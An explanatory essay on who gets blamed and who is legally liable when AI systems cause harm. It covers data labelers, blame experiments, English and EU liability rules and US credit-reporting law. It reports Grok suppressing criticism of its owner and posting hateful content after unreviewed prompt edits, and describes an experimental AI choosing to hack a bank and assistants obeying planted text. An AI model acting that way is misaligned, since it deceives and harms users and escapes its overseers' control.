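A theatre owner who loses a grant because of a stranger's comment on her website gets the blame that the stranger deserves. Whether people deserve blame depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have prevented, but whether they receive it also depends on whether anyone can see them, how soon the public wants an explanation, and who provides one.

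### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people may blame someone who had little control over it. She expects that person to be "the nearest human operator". She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never made the standard correction. French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story didn't mention until its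 second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes.

The airspeed reading was a run-time input, so in this case the people who received a bad input got more of the blame than the company that supplied the sensors. Something similar happened after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A maintenance worker had left a valve closed two days earlier, and managers had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. But most coverage was about the control room operators, who had shut off pumps because of misleading instrument readings. Elish observes that "human error" generally means an operator's error, not a designer's.

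This suggests that data labelers are fairly safe from public blame, because they are far from the accident and few people know they exist. Timing also protects them. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine became public almost two years after the first one. By then, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. Tracing an error back to training data is slow, so the public would probably have blamed somebody else before anyone thought of the labelers.

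Record-keepers are more exposed to blame, because an investigator can find a wrong entry in minutes. When a London man received a false diabetes diagnosis, the health service blamed human error by the employee who had saved the wrong file, although software had invented the diagnosis. She only partly fits Elish's description of a person in a crumple zone, since saving the right file was her job and she could have done it. But she both entered the data and was the last person to check the software's work, and people who do both seem the input preparers most likely to end up in a crumple zone.

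Clients can also blame labelers without the public hearing about it. A client who thinks the labels are bad can refuse to pay for them, and the clients Rothschild and colleagues studied were quick to suspect the workers. If the fault is actually in the guide, the labeler loses money and the client still believes the guide is good. This closely resembles what Elish describes, except that it happens in private.

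Elish chose famous accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't tell us how often people misplace blame. For that we need experiments.

### Blaming the AI system, its developer and its user

For *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, who applied for a job as a software developer and was rejected by the company's AI system. The system gave no reason, or said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company deserved.

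The other two studies, with 406 and 538 people, were set in an imaginary emergency room. An AI system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient, again with or without a discriminatory reason. After waiting eight hours, Taylor either saw a doctor and got medicine, or died.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's ratings that a factor explains after allowing for the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

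| What varied | AI system | Developer | User (company or hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given, hiring study | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Reason given, first hospital study | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Reason given, second hospital study | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Whether the patient died, first hospital study | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Whether the patient died, second hospital study | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

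An unfair reason from the system mostly increased blame for the developer, while a death mostly increased blame for the hospital. An ordinary reason had little effect on how much people blamed anyone. Lima and colleagues think people blamed each party for what it seemed to control, since developers decide how a system explains itself and hospitals decide how to use it.

Developers may be getting some blame that belongs to the people who chose the data. A real hiring system is more likely to discriminate because it learned from old hiring decisions than because a programmer wrote a rule to reject women. Participants couldn't blame whoever chose the data, because the story didn't mention such a person and the form had no box for one.

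In these studies, how much people blamed the AI system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who did blame it did not blame the developer any less. People who stressed the machine's role in their written answers rated the developer's blame about a third of a point higher than others did.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. About 36% of them gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

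Three jurors who judged the leaked manuscript case each began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When the AI system was removed from the list, one juror moved all 15 points to the company. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45% but lowered the company to 30%, so this juror blamed the company less after the AI system was removed.

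In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes people who, like the second juror, kept everyone's relative share the same. Excluding such proportional changes, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

The two sets of results are compatible. Lima and colleagues let participants rate each party separately, so blaming the machine didn't have to reduce the blame given to anyone else. Nguyen and colleagues had participants divide a fixed total, as people must when they decide who pays compensation. The public can be fully angry at every party at once. But when compensation is divided, blaming a machine can do real damage by reducing the share assigned to people. No version of the case included anyone who had supplied data, so we don't know whether some of the machine's share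 would have gone to them.

### Early and late causes in a chain

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) summarise psychological research on how people judge a sequence of actions that leads to harm. People generally treat the later action as more of a cause, and they judge intentional and foreseeable actions more harshly than accidents. But the order matters much less if the earlier person broke a rule and the later one didn't.

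A labeler who follows her guide is likely to receive little blame on all these counts. A clerk who types pounds instead of kilograms is likely to receive more, particularly if everyone after her follows the rules. But some broken rules are much easier to see than others. A wrong number stays in the record, while a manager's failure to ask about an abbreviation is noticed only if somebody looks for it.

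Carro and Lagnado's five experiments all involved hacking into bank accounts, and in four of them the hacker was an AI system. In the first, a user told the system only to "generate money quickly", and it chose on its own to hack the bank. Fifty people rated the system at 78 out of 100 for blame and the user at 45. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and people rated him at 87 and the system at 47. Being further from the theft than the system reduced the user's blame only when the system seemed to make its own decision.

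Another experiment added a developer. In one story, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both stories and about equally blameworthy. This is surprising because knowingly ignoring a danger usually seems worse than failing to look for one. However, the stories also differed in what the user had done, which may have affected the result. The experiment still suggests that people will blame someone far back in the causal chain if they learn of a check that person should have made.

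Adding the developer also reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI system. Splitting the system into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans had a similar effect. When the system itself chose to hack, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, even though he had done the same thing. Participants did not have to divide a fixed total of blame.

If this holds for other kinds of harm, a company could look less guilty just by describing its supply chain in more detail. A hospital that mentioned the labeling firm, the data broker and the developer might get less blame for a missed cancer referral than one that mentioned only "our software", even if both had done the same thing. The problem of many hands would then also affect how people judge a case.

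Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI system asked for money and a person decided to rob the bank. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for the AI system when it made the same choice. Many labelers now accept or reject labels that software suggests, and they may likewise be blamed more than the software for the same wrong label. However, robbing a bank is very different from misreading a letter, and all the participants came from Britain or the United States.

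### Blaming the machine, or the data

Scapegoating means moving blame onto a target that deserves it less, usually to protect someone more powerful. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that an AI system can become a scapegoat, but they think dismissing the public's anger at machines wastes useful information. They sort complaints into three kinds. "I don't know how it works" suggests the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests an institution has given the system too much authority. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests the system has done something morally unacceptable.

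This is an opinion article, and its scheme would need testing. The scheme also works less well for faults far upstream. The woman whose cancer referral went into the routine pile might complain that nobody could explain the delay, which is a good reason to question the hospital. But patients won't complain about a four-page labeling guide they have never heard of, so somebody would have to keep asking questions until they reached the guide.

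Killoran and Park discuss a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care that doctors had approved, and that it knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made all the decisions. Killoran and Park warn about institutions that say "the algorithm made the decision", but UnitedHealth attributes the decisions to its own reviewers, who would make a convenient crumple zone if they had little freedom to disagree with the tool.

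People who build AI often blame something other than themselves. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study that included AI developers, found that participants most often attributed responsibility for AI's effects on society to the data. One participant, Paul, said there was "no such thing as bias in an AI". Another, Manish, thought developers couldn't avoid responsibility so easily: "We just can't blindly close our eyes and say 'data in, data out.'"

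Blaming the data usually leaves nobody responsible, though it sounds like a way of blaming the people who prepared them. Nissenbaum found the same fault in blaming the computer. Somebody chose the photographs, somebody wrote the categories and somebody decided not to pay for a second check. These may be three different people, and one of them may work for the developer.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

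No study appears to have tested whether people would blame a labeler for an AI system's harmful mistake. The recent experiments omit labelers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, asked people to rank who was responsible for everyday mistakes, such as a wrong answer in a student's maths homework, but the only choices were the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system.

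The closest test is an older study about art, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020). Participants read a story similar to a real sale in 2018, when Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 and all the money went to the French art collective that had selected and printed it. They then judged everyone involved, including the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who invented the algorithm, and a "crowd" whose labor had created the inputs. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

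In research on art made with an AI system, participants assigned the most responsibility to the artist, followed by the curator, the technologist and finally the crowd. In the second of two studies, which had roughly 320 participants to judge from the published statistics, people also divided the prize money or the fine, and the order was the same. Describing the AI system as an artist instead of a tool moved responsibility from the human artist to the technologist, but made no significant difference to the crowd's share of the money. All the participants came from Mechanical Turk, where many people label data for a living, so they might have been expected to take an interest in the crowd.

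| Study | Who could receive blame or responsibility | Anyone who prepared data? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | AI system, developer, user | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AI system (at first), deployer, user, victim | No |
| Carro and Lagnado | AI system or its parts, user, sometimes developer | No |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | AI system, developer or deployer, user | No |
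| Epstein and colleagues | AI system, artist, curator, technologist, crowd | Yes, the crowd |

We can't learn about labeling errors from the art study, because the crowd hadn't done anything wrong. A better experiment could use the hospital's letter-sorting software and vary three things. Either a labeler would get a training letter wrong, or a clerk would get one patient's record wrong. That person would either follow a guide that left out "2WW" or ignore one that explained it. The story would either describe her as a person with a job or mention only an error in "the data".

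That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so eight versions would take 512 people. Participants would rate the labeler or clerk, the guide's author, the developer, the hospital and the AI system separately, then divide 100 points among them. Using both methods would show whether blame for the labeler adds to the blame for everyone else or replaces it.

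If people blame the labeler only when she ignores the guide, they are responding to what she deserves. But if merely describing her leads people to blame her more and the guide's writer less, even when she followed the guide, then labelers avoid blame only while they go unnoticed, which would matter to people who campaign to make data work more visible.

### Grok's changing instructions

Companies that explain a failure in public can choose whom to mention. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain three times why its chatbot Grok had misbehaved, and each time the cause involved Grok's standing instructions.

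In February, users of the social network X noticed an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. He didn't name the employee but said they had come from OpenAI, a rival, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk had not been involved. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

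Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" An engineer at OpenAI, which competes with xAI and so was not a neutral observer, accused xAI's managers of blaming an employee to protect themselves.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. This time it said plainly that a review process existed and that the change had bypassed it. It promised to publish the instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that it also promised to add checks so that employees couldn't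 change the instructions on their own. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* pointed out that xAI didn't disclose who had made the change. xAI also didn't disclose what had happened to that person.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path" that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. It removed the old code and published the new instructions. But Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that just before the posts, xAI had also updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI's explanation blamed the code rather than the people who wrote the instructions and approved the update.

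### When naming a person explains the failure

The employee in February deserves some of the blame. They wrote the instruction, they could easily have asked a colleague, and it isn't hard to see why a chatbot shouldn't hide criticism of its owner. They are a poor example of a moral crumple zone because they had much more control than a labeler or a pilot with frozen instruments.

Babuschkin's account doesn't explain how the change reached the public. If reviewers saw the change and let it through, they share the blame, like a checker who passes a wrong label. If it could go live without review, whoever designed the process is at fault. The employee's previous job explains neither failure. "Culture" is also a weak safeguard, since every company has new employees who haven't absorbed it.

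The person who made the change in May may be more to blame, because people who get round a review usually know about it. But xAI also had less of an excuse by then. The February incident had shown that one employee's sentence could change what Grok told everyone, and whatever xAI did in response, somebody could still do it three months later. Its managers were in much the same position as the ward manager who knew about last month's mix-ups between pounds and kilograms.

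The replacement test for labelers also applies here. If another employee with the same access could have made the same change the next day, naming the first employee hides the fact that a check was missing. Naming a person explains more when they had to get around a check that would have stopped their colleagues, for instance by using a stolen password. Even then, the company should say how they did it, because someone else may try the same thing.

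The opposite mistake is to mention nobody, as xAI did in July. An organisation can withhold a junior employee's name, and has good reasons to when strangers online are angry. But it should at least tell the public which job included checking the update and whether anyone checked it. Otherwise, as Thompson argued about the September 11 inquiry, the next person in that job learns nothing from the failure.

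A labeling firm could face the same choice after the delayed cancer referral. It could announce that it had dismissed the labeler who marked the woman's letter, or a very similar one, as routine. This might satisfy the hospital for a while, but the other 59 labelers would still be using the same guide.

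## Legal liability for supplying bad data

Dismissing a labeler would not compensate the woman whose cancer referral went into the routine pile. Whoever compensates her need not be the person most to blame. A company may have to pay because it was careless, because one of its employees was, or just because it sold a defective product.

### Where the cost should start and end

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

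Suppose everyone's time in the letter case costs £20 an hour. The manager at the labeling firm could have prevented the error by talking to a booking clerk for ten minutes, at a cost of about £7 for the two of them. The developer could have paid a clerk £40 to spend two hours checking a sample of the labels. Having the sixty labelers each spend ten minutes looking up abbreviations would have cost £200, and having twenty hospitals each run a two-hour test would have cost £800. On this reasoning, the labeling firm should pay because it could have prevented the error at the lowest cost.

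The patient would struggle to sue the labeling firm, because she has never heard of it and it may be on another continent or out of business. Liability changes people's behaviour only if they know about the risk and could afford to pay. A labeler who earns $2 an hour could never pay £100,000, so making the labeler liable would do little for the patient and might frighten careful people away from the job.

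Another approach is to let the victim claim from one party that is easy to find, and leave that party to recover the money from the others. The hospital pays the woman, the developer pays the hospital, and the labeling firm pays the developer. If every claim succeeds, the cost still ends up with the labeling firm, which could have prevented the harm most cheaply. But each claim needs lawyers, and if a company is bankrupt or has a contract limiting what it owes, whoever is claiming from it bears the unrecovered loss. Brown wants regulators to require companies to share information in ways that make such claims possible along the supply chain.

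### What a data supplier owes in England

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led, government-backed group, published a Legal Statement on liability for harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. It leaves out data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI.

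The Statement isn't binding, though Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expects it to influence judges. Very few cases about AI have reached the courts, so the Statement is best read as a prediction by well-informed lawyers. They conclude that existing law is mostly adequate. Whittaker, who was in the expert group that advised the drafters, lists data providers as participants in the supply chain. But the examples law firms have picked out concern developers, hospitals and professionals, so working out what a data supplier would owe takes some inference.

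The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the chain, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A data supplier's liability to its customer therefore depends largely on what it promised. If the labeling firm promised that 95% of its labels would follow the guide, it could have kept that promise while mislabeling every "2WW" letter, because the guide didn't mention them. If it promised medically correct labels, it broke the contract. Even then, Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that it may be hard to establish which company controlled or influenced a particular output.

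The woman has no contract with the labeling firm, so she would have to sue it for negligence and show that it owed her a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that this question gets harder further up the supply chain. In the taskforce's example, a developer sells software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. A company that makes a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it couldn't foresee.

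A firm that labels hospital letters for a hospital product looks more like the first company. It knew that the labels would affect how soon patients were seen, and it could have guessed that nobody would reread the letters in the routine pile. A company that sells speech recordings from a catalogue, as Appen did, looks more like the second. This difference gives suppliers an awkward reason not to ask what their data are for. The words "should have known" limit the advantage of not asking, because a court can consider what a sensible supplier would have found out.

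A&O Shearman points out a similar oddity in the taskforce's view that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. This seems to punish the developer for being helpful, and the same could apply to a data supplier that sends its customers corrections. A&O Shearman answers that stopping the updates would probably be worse for the developer, because more people would be hurt and a court might find it careless to stop.

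An individual labeler is much less likely to be held liable. It would be hard to show that she owed a duty to a patient she knew nothing about. If she did owe one, a court would compare her with a reasonable person in her position, much as the replacement test does. The labeler who marked 670 letters in forty minutes would fail that comparison, but her haste didn't cause the "2WW" errors.

Bad labels may create more legal risk for the developer than for anyone who made them. When software has learned its own rules, even its developer may not know what they are. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce therefore expects courts to look at the data the software learned from and at how the developer tested it. A developer would have trouble defending its testing if it had used only labels from the firm that supplied the training labels. If it then sued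 the firm for negligence, the court might reduce its damages because the developer was partly at fault.

### Proving that the data caused the harm

English courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's mistake. In the letter case, an expert could correct the 300 wrong labels, retrain the software and see where it puts the woman's letter. Mandagere reports that the taskforce recommends such experiments to fill gaps in the evidence.

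Some gaps in the evidence exist because a company failed to keep records. If a defendant should have recorded something but didn't, a court can take a generous view of the claimant's evidence and a critical view of the defendant's. A court could do this to the labeling firm that deleted its labelers' notes, if the firm had a duty to keep them. The firm would have a good argument that it didn't, since nobody had told it that patients might one day need the notes.

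The but-for test has trouble with cases like an 11–0 vote, where no single voter changes the result. Suppose two careless labeling firms each supplied 250 wrong labels, and 200 would have been enough to spoil the software. Each firm could argue that the other's labels would have done the damage anyway. English law sometimes lets a claimant succeed by showing that each wrongdoer made a "material contribution" to the harm. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by an AI system, that carelessly pollute the same river.

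This wouldn't make all sixty labelers liable, because the principle applies only to wrongdoers. A labeler who followed a bad guide with reasonable care is not a wrongdoer, however many of her labels were wrong.

Causation is even harder to prove when nobody can tell whose data did the damage. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers, and scientists couldn't tell which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed them to claim from employers who had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks a court might also approach causation differently for AI, because nobody can see inside the system. A&O Shearman notes that courts haven't applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury, so a business that lost money through bad data can't count on it.

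A data supplier probably couldn't successfully argue that the software made its own decision and so broke the link between the labels and the harm. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares an AI system to a child, whose actions usually don't break the chain of causation even when deliberate. The supplier would do better to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do.

An AI developer has a stronger defence if a criminal misuses its system. The taskforce compares developers to a knife manufacturer, who generally isn't liable when somebody commits a stabbing. A developer can still be liable if it releases something obviously dangerous without safeguards, or if it could and should have stopped the misuse, but the taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because one misused model could do far more damage than one knife.

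The comparison seems to work for data suppliers in ordinary cases. A company that sells photographs of street signs, for example, shouldn't have to pay if a thief uses them to plan a robbery. The comparison works less well for a supplier that accepts documents from strangers, never checks them for poisoning and promises customers that the data are clean, because protecting customers from wrongdoers was part of what it sold. An individual labeler will almost never have enough control over later uses to support this kind of claim.

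### Employers and hospitals

If the clerk who typed 154 was negligent, the hospital would be vicariously liable for her mistake because it employed her. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person that can commit a wrong.

In theory, an employer that has paid compensation for an employee's carelessness can recover the money from that employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, a co-worker. The employer's insurers compensated the father and then successfully sued the son. Many people thought the result was terrible, and British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. This agreement is part of what protects a careless labeler or clerk from being sued by an employer's insurers.

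Platforms often treat labelers as independent contractors rather than employees, and English courts generally don't hold a company liable for a true contractor's negligence. If a contractor carelessly labels a tumour as healthy tissue, she may be the only person who has committed a wrong, though a patient would gain nothing by suing her. The platform could still be liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing unqualified people or not checking their work.

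A hospital can't escape liability by hiring contractors to do part of its job, because it owes patients a "non-delegable" duty. The Supreme Court explained this kind of duty in *Woodland v Essex* (2013), after a pupil suffered a serious brain injury at a school swimming lesson that a contractor had organised. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe how the taskforce applies it to AI. If a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in the tool injures a patient, the trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer. It has to pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer.

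Under this arrangement, the victim has to find only one defendant. It would probably help the woman in the letter case, since deciding how soon to see a patient is part of caring for her. But the labeling firm may not end up paying any of the compensation. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the hospital can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable for the woman's injury, so it would have to show that the labeling firm owed her a duty of care. The developer could instead rely on its contract with the firm, if its terms allowed.

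The bigger weakness is that liability usually requires somebody to be at fault. England has strict liability for defective products, but Whittaker says that under current law it is unlikely to cover pure software. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for Parliament, is examining this. The taskforce, quoted by Freshfields, says that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the patient.

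Unlike the taskforce, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, thinks the law offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce is saying that judges have suitable principles, and an injured person may still lack the money or evidence to bring a case.

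### When data counts as part of a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to pay if a defect in its product causes harm, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

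The claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. One misfiled letter might not prove this, because no sorting software is perfect. Software that puts every letter containing "2WW" in the routine pile is a much clearer case. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but this would be hard to prove when any booking clerk could explain the abbreviation.

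The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things people use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss. If a badly trained hiring system rejected a woman because of her sex, she would have to rely on other laws.

It is less clear whether the company that supplied the data would also be liable. According to the directive's introductory notes, "information" is not a product, and the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's top court took a similar view under the old rules in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

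On that basis, a dataset sold by itself isn't a product. But the maker of a defective component can also be liable, and the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it. The patient's lawyer could argue that a set of labeled letters is an intangible item that the developer built into its software. The labeling firm's lawyer could reply that the exclusion of information would mean little if information became a component whenever someone trained a model on it. Another problem for the patient's argument is that the trained model may not contain the letters in any recognisable form.

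The labeling firm seems to have the slightly better argument, but nobody will know until a court decides. Either way, the developer has to pay the patient if the labels made the software defective.

Live data are easier to fit into the directive because it covers "related services". A related service is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. It counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. One of the directive's examples is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system.

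Suppose a carmaker arranges for a data company to send its cars information about closed roads. The company wrongly reports that a collapsed bridge is open, and a car follows the route into the river. The data company could be liable if the following are all true:

1. The car's navigation couldn't perform one of its functions without the feed.
2. The carmaker supplied the feed, or authorised or consented to its connection.
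3. The feed was defective and made the car's navigation defective.
4. That defect caused an injury or another kind of harm that the directive covers.

The data company might still argue that it supplied only information, but that would be hard to win, because a traffic feed is only information and the lawmakers chose it as an example. They may have been thinking mainly of a feed that stops working, but a feed that reports the wrong roads seems at least as dangerous.

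The second condition matters for thermostats that use readings from a weather service. If the manufacturer presents the weather feed as part of the thermostat, it has probably made the feed a component. The manufacturer hasn't consented to a free feed that the owner connects herself merely because the thermostat allows it. The owners of the thermometers are even further removed from liability, because they sell no service to the manufacturer and many of them aren't acting commercially.

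A component maker isn't liable if the defect resulted from the product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. This defence would suit many labeling firms, because a firm that faithfully followed the developer's guide could pass responsibility back to the developer. The firm in the letter case would find this harder because its own manager wrote the guide.

If two companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The one that pays can seek a share from the other under national law. No contract can reduce what the injured person is entitled to. If either company is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. This rule works quite well for a labeling firm on another continent, provided that the firm counts as a component maker.

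The company also can't reduce its liability by blaming an outsider who exploited a defect. If an AI assistant is defective because it obeys planted text, its manufacturer would have to compensate the victim in full, however much blame the person who planted the text deserves. The knife manufacturer in the English example is treated more leniently, but its product isn't defective merely because it can cut.

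A court can also help claimants with evidence by ordering the defendant to disclose what it knows. If the technology still makes the case excessively hard to prove, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A patient would then not have to explain how 300 bad labels affected a model and led to a five-month delay.

An individual labeler faces little risk of liability under these rules. A "manufacturer" can be a person as well as a company, but marking letters for a wage is very different from making and selling a product. The clerk who types in a patient's weight is probably at even less risk, since she works for the user and has no part in making the product. But if the software accepts an impossible weight without a warning, the manufacturer may be liable for a defect.

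### American credit records

The United States put duties directly on people who supply records long before modern AI. American lenders use credit reports to decide who gets a loan, and credit bureaus compile these reports from information that banks, debt collectors and others send them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act calls these suppliers "furnishers", and their duties are in *§ 1681s–2* of the U.S. Code.

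| The furnisher's duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Not to report information it knows, or has good reason to believe, is wrong | Federal agencies and state officials |
| To correct promptly whatever it finds to be wrong or incomplete | Federal agencies and state officials |
| To mark information as disputed when the consumer disputes it | Federal agencies and state officials |
| To investigate certain disputes that the consumer sends it directly | Federal agencies and state officials |
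| To investigate a dispute that a credit bureau passes on | Federal agencies, state officials and the consumer |

The second duty would have been useful at Minab, where an analyst noticed a change but the correction never reached the main database. A furnisher in that position must tell the bureau and stop reporting the old information.

Strangely, the first duty doesn't apply to a furnisher that clearly gives consumers an address for reporting mistakes. That furnisher must instead stop reporting an item once a consumer has written to the address about it and the item is in fact wrong. So a lender can shift much of the work of finding errors onto its customers by publishing an address.

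Consumers themselves can enforce only the last duty in the table, and only if they complain to the bureau. The bureau passes the dispute to the lender, which creates a duty that the consumer can enforce in court. Someone who finds a false debt on her report and writes only to the lender that reported it can't sue under the Act if the lender ignores her.

People generally can't sue a furnisher that corrects an error within 30 days of a dispute, even if they have already lost a house because of the error. Protect Borrowers' *Big Data & Big Errors* (2021) calls this a "free pass" for furnishers. Protect Borrowers campaigns for debtors, but its criticism follows from how the Act works. Private lawsuits give furnishers a reason to correct an error after a complaint, but much less reason to get the record right the first time.

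A furnisher that repeatedly fails to correct its data can still face large damages. Nelson Mullins' *Fair Credit Reporting Act disputes* describes a mortgage borrower whose credit report listed the same account twice, once as in foreclosure. Over 17 months the credit bureau sent the furnisher 23 requests to check the entry, and the furnisher kept confirming wrong information or correcting only part of it. A jury awarded $6,128.39 in compensation and $2.5 million in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to $600,000, still about 98 times the compensation.

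A consumer whose complaint is hard to check is much less likely to succeed. *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (Tymkovich, 2026) concerned a man whose daughter had rented a flat in his name, using his driving licence and social security number. She fell behind with the rent, and a debt collector reported the debt as his. He said that an unknown thief had stolen his identity. The collector compared the documents, found they matched and went on reporting the debt. A jury awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress.

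In July 2026 a federal appeals court overturned the award. It held that a consumer must show an error that the furnisher could have verified objectively and readily. Whether Ward was a victim of identity theft depended on whether he was telling the truth, and the documents connected him to the debt. According to McGuireWoods, four other federal appeals courts already used the same test.

There is some justification for this, because a debt collector can't hold a trial every time somebody denies a debt, and some people would lie. Orrick (2026) summarises a similar case in which the court worried about people erasing genuine debts by alleging fraud. The court also refused to treat a furnisher's later decision to delete an account as proof that its first investigation was poor, because doing so would discourage furnishers from correcting mistakes.

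But the rule leaves some people with a false record and no remedy against the company that supplied it. On Calabresi's reasoning, the landlord might have been a better target for liability than Ward or the collector, because meeting the new tenant in person and looking at the photograph on the licence would have taken about a minute.

### Whether the duties work

Errors are still common in credit reports. A 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, found that one consumer in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) adds that one in 20 had an error serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for one, and that surveys in 2021 and 2024 found similar rates.

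One in five is a poor error rate for a system that has placed accuracy duties on furnishers since the 1990s. But the rate might be even higher without those duties, and some of the mistakes are the bureaus' own, such as mixing up two people with similar names.

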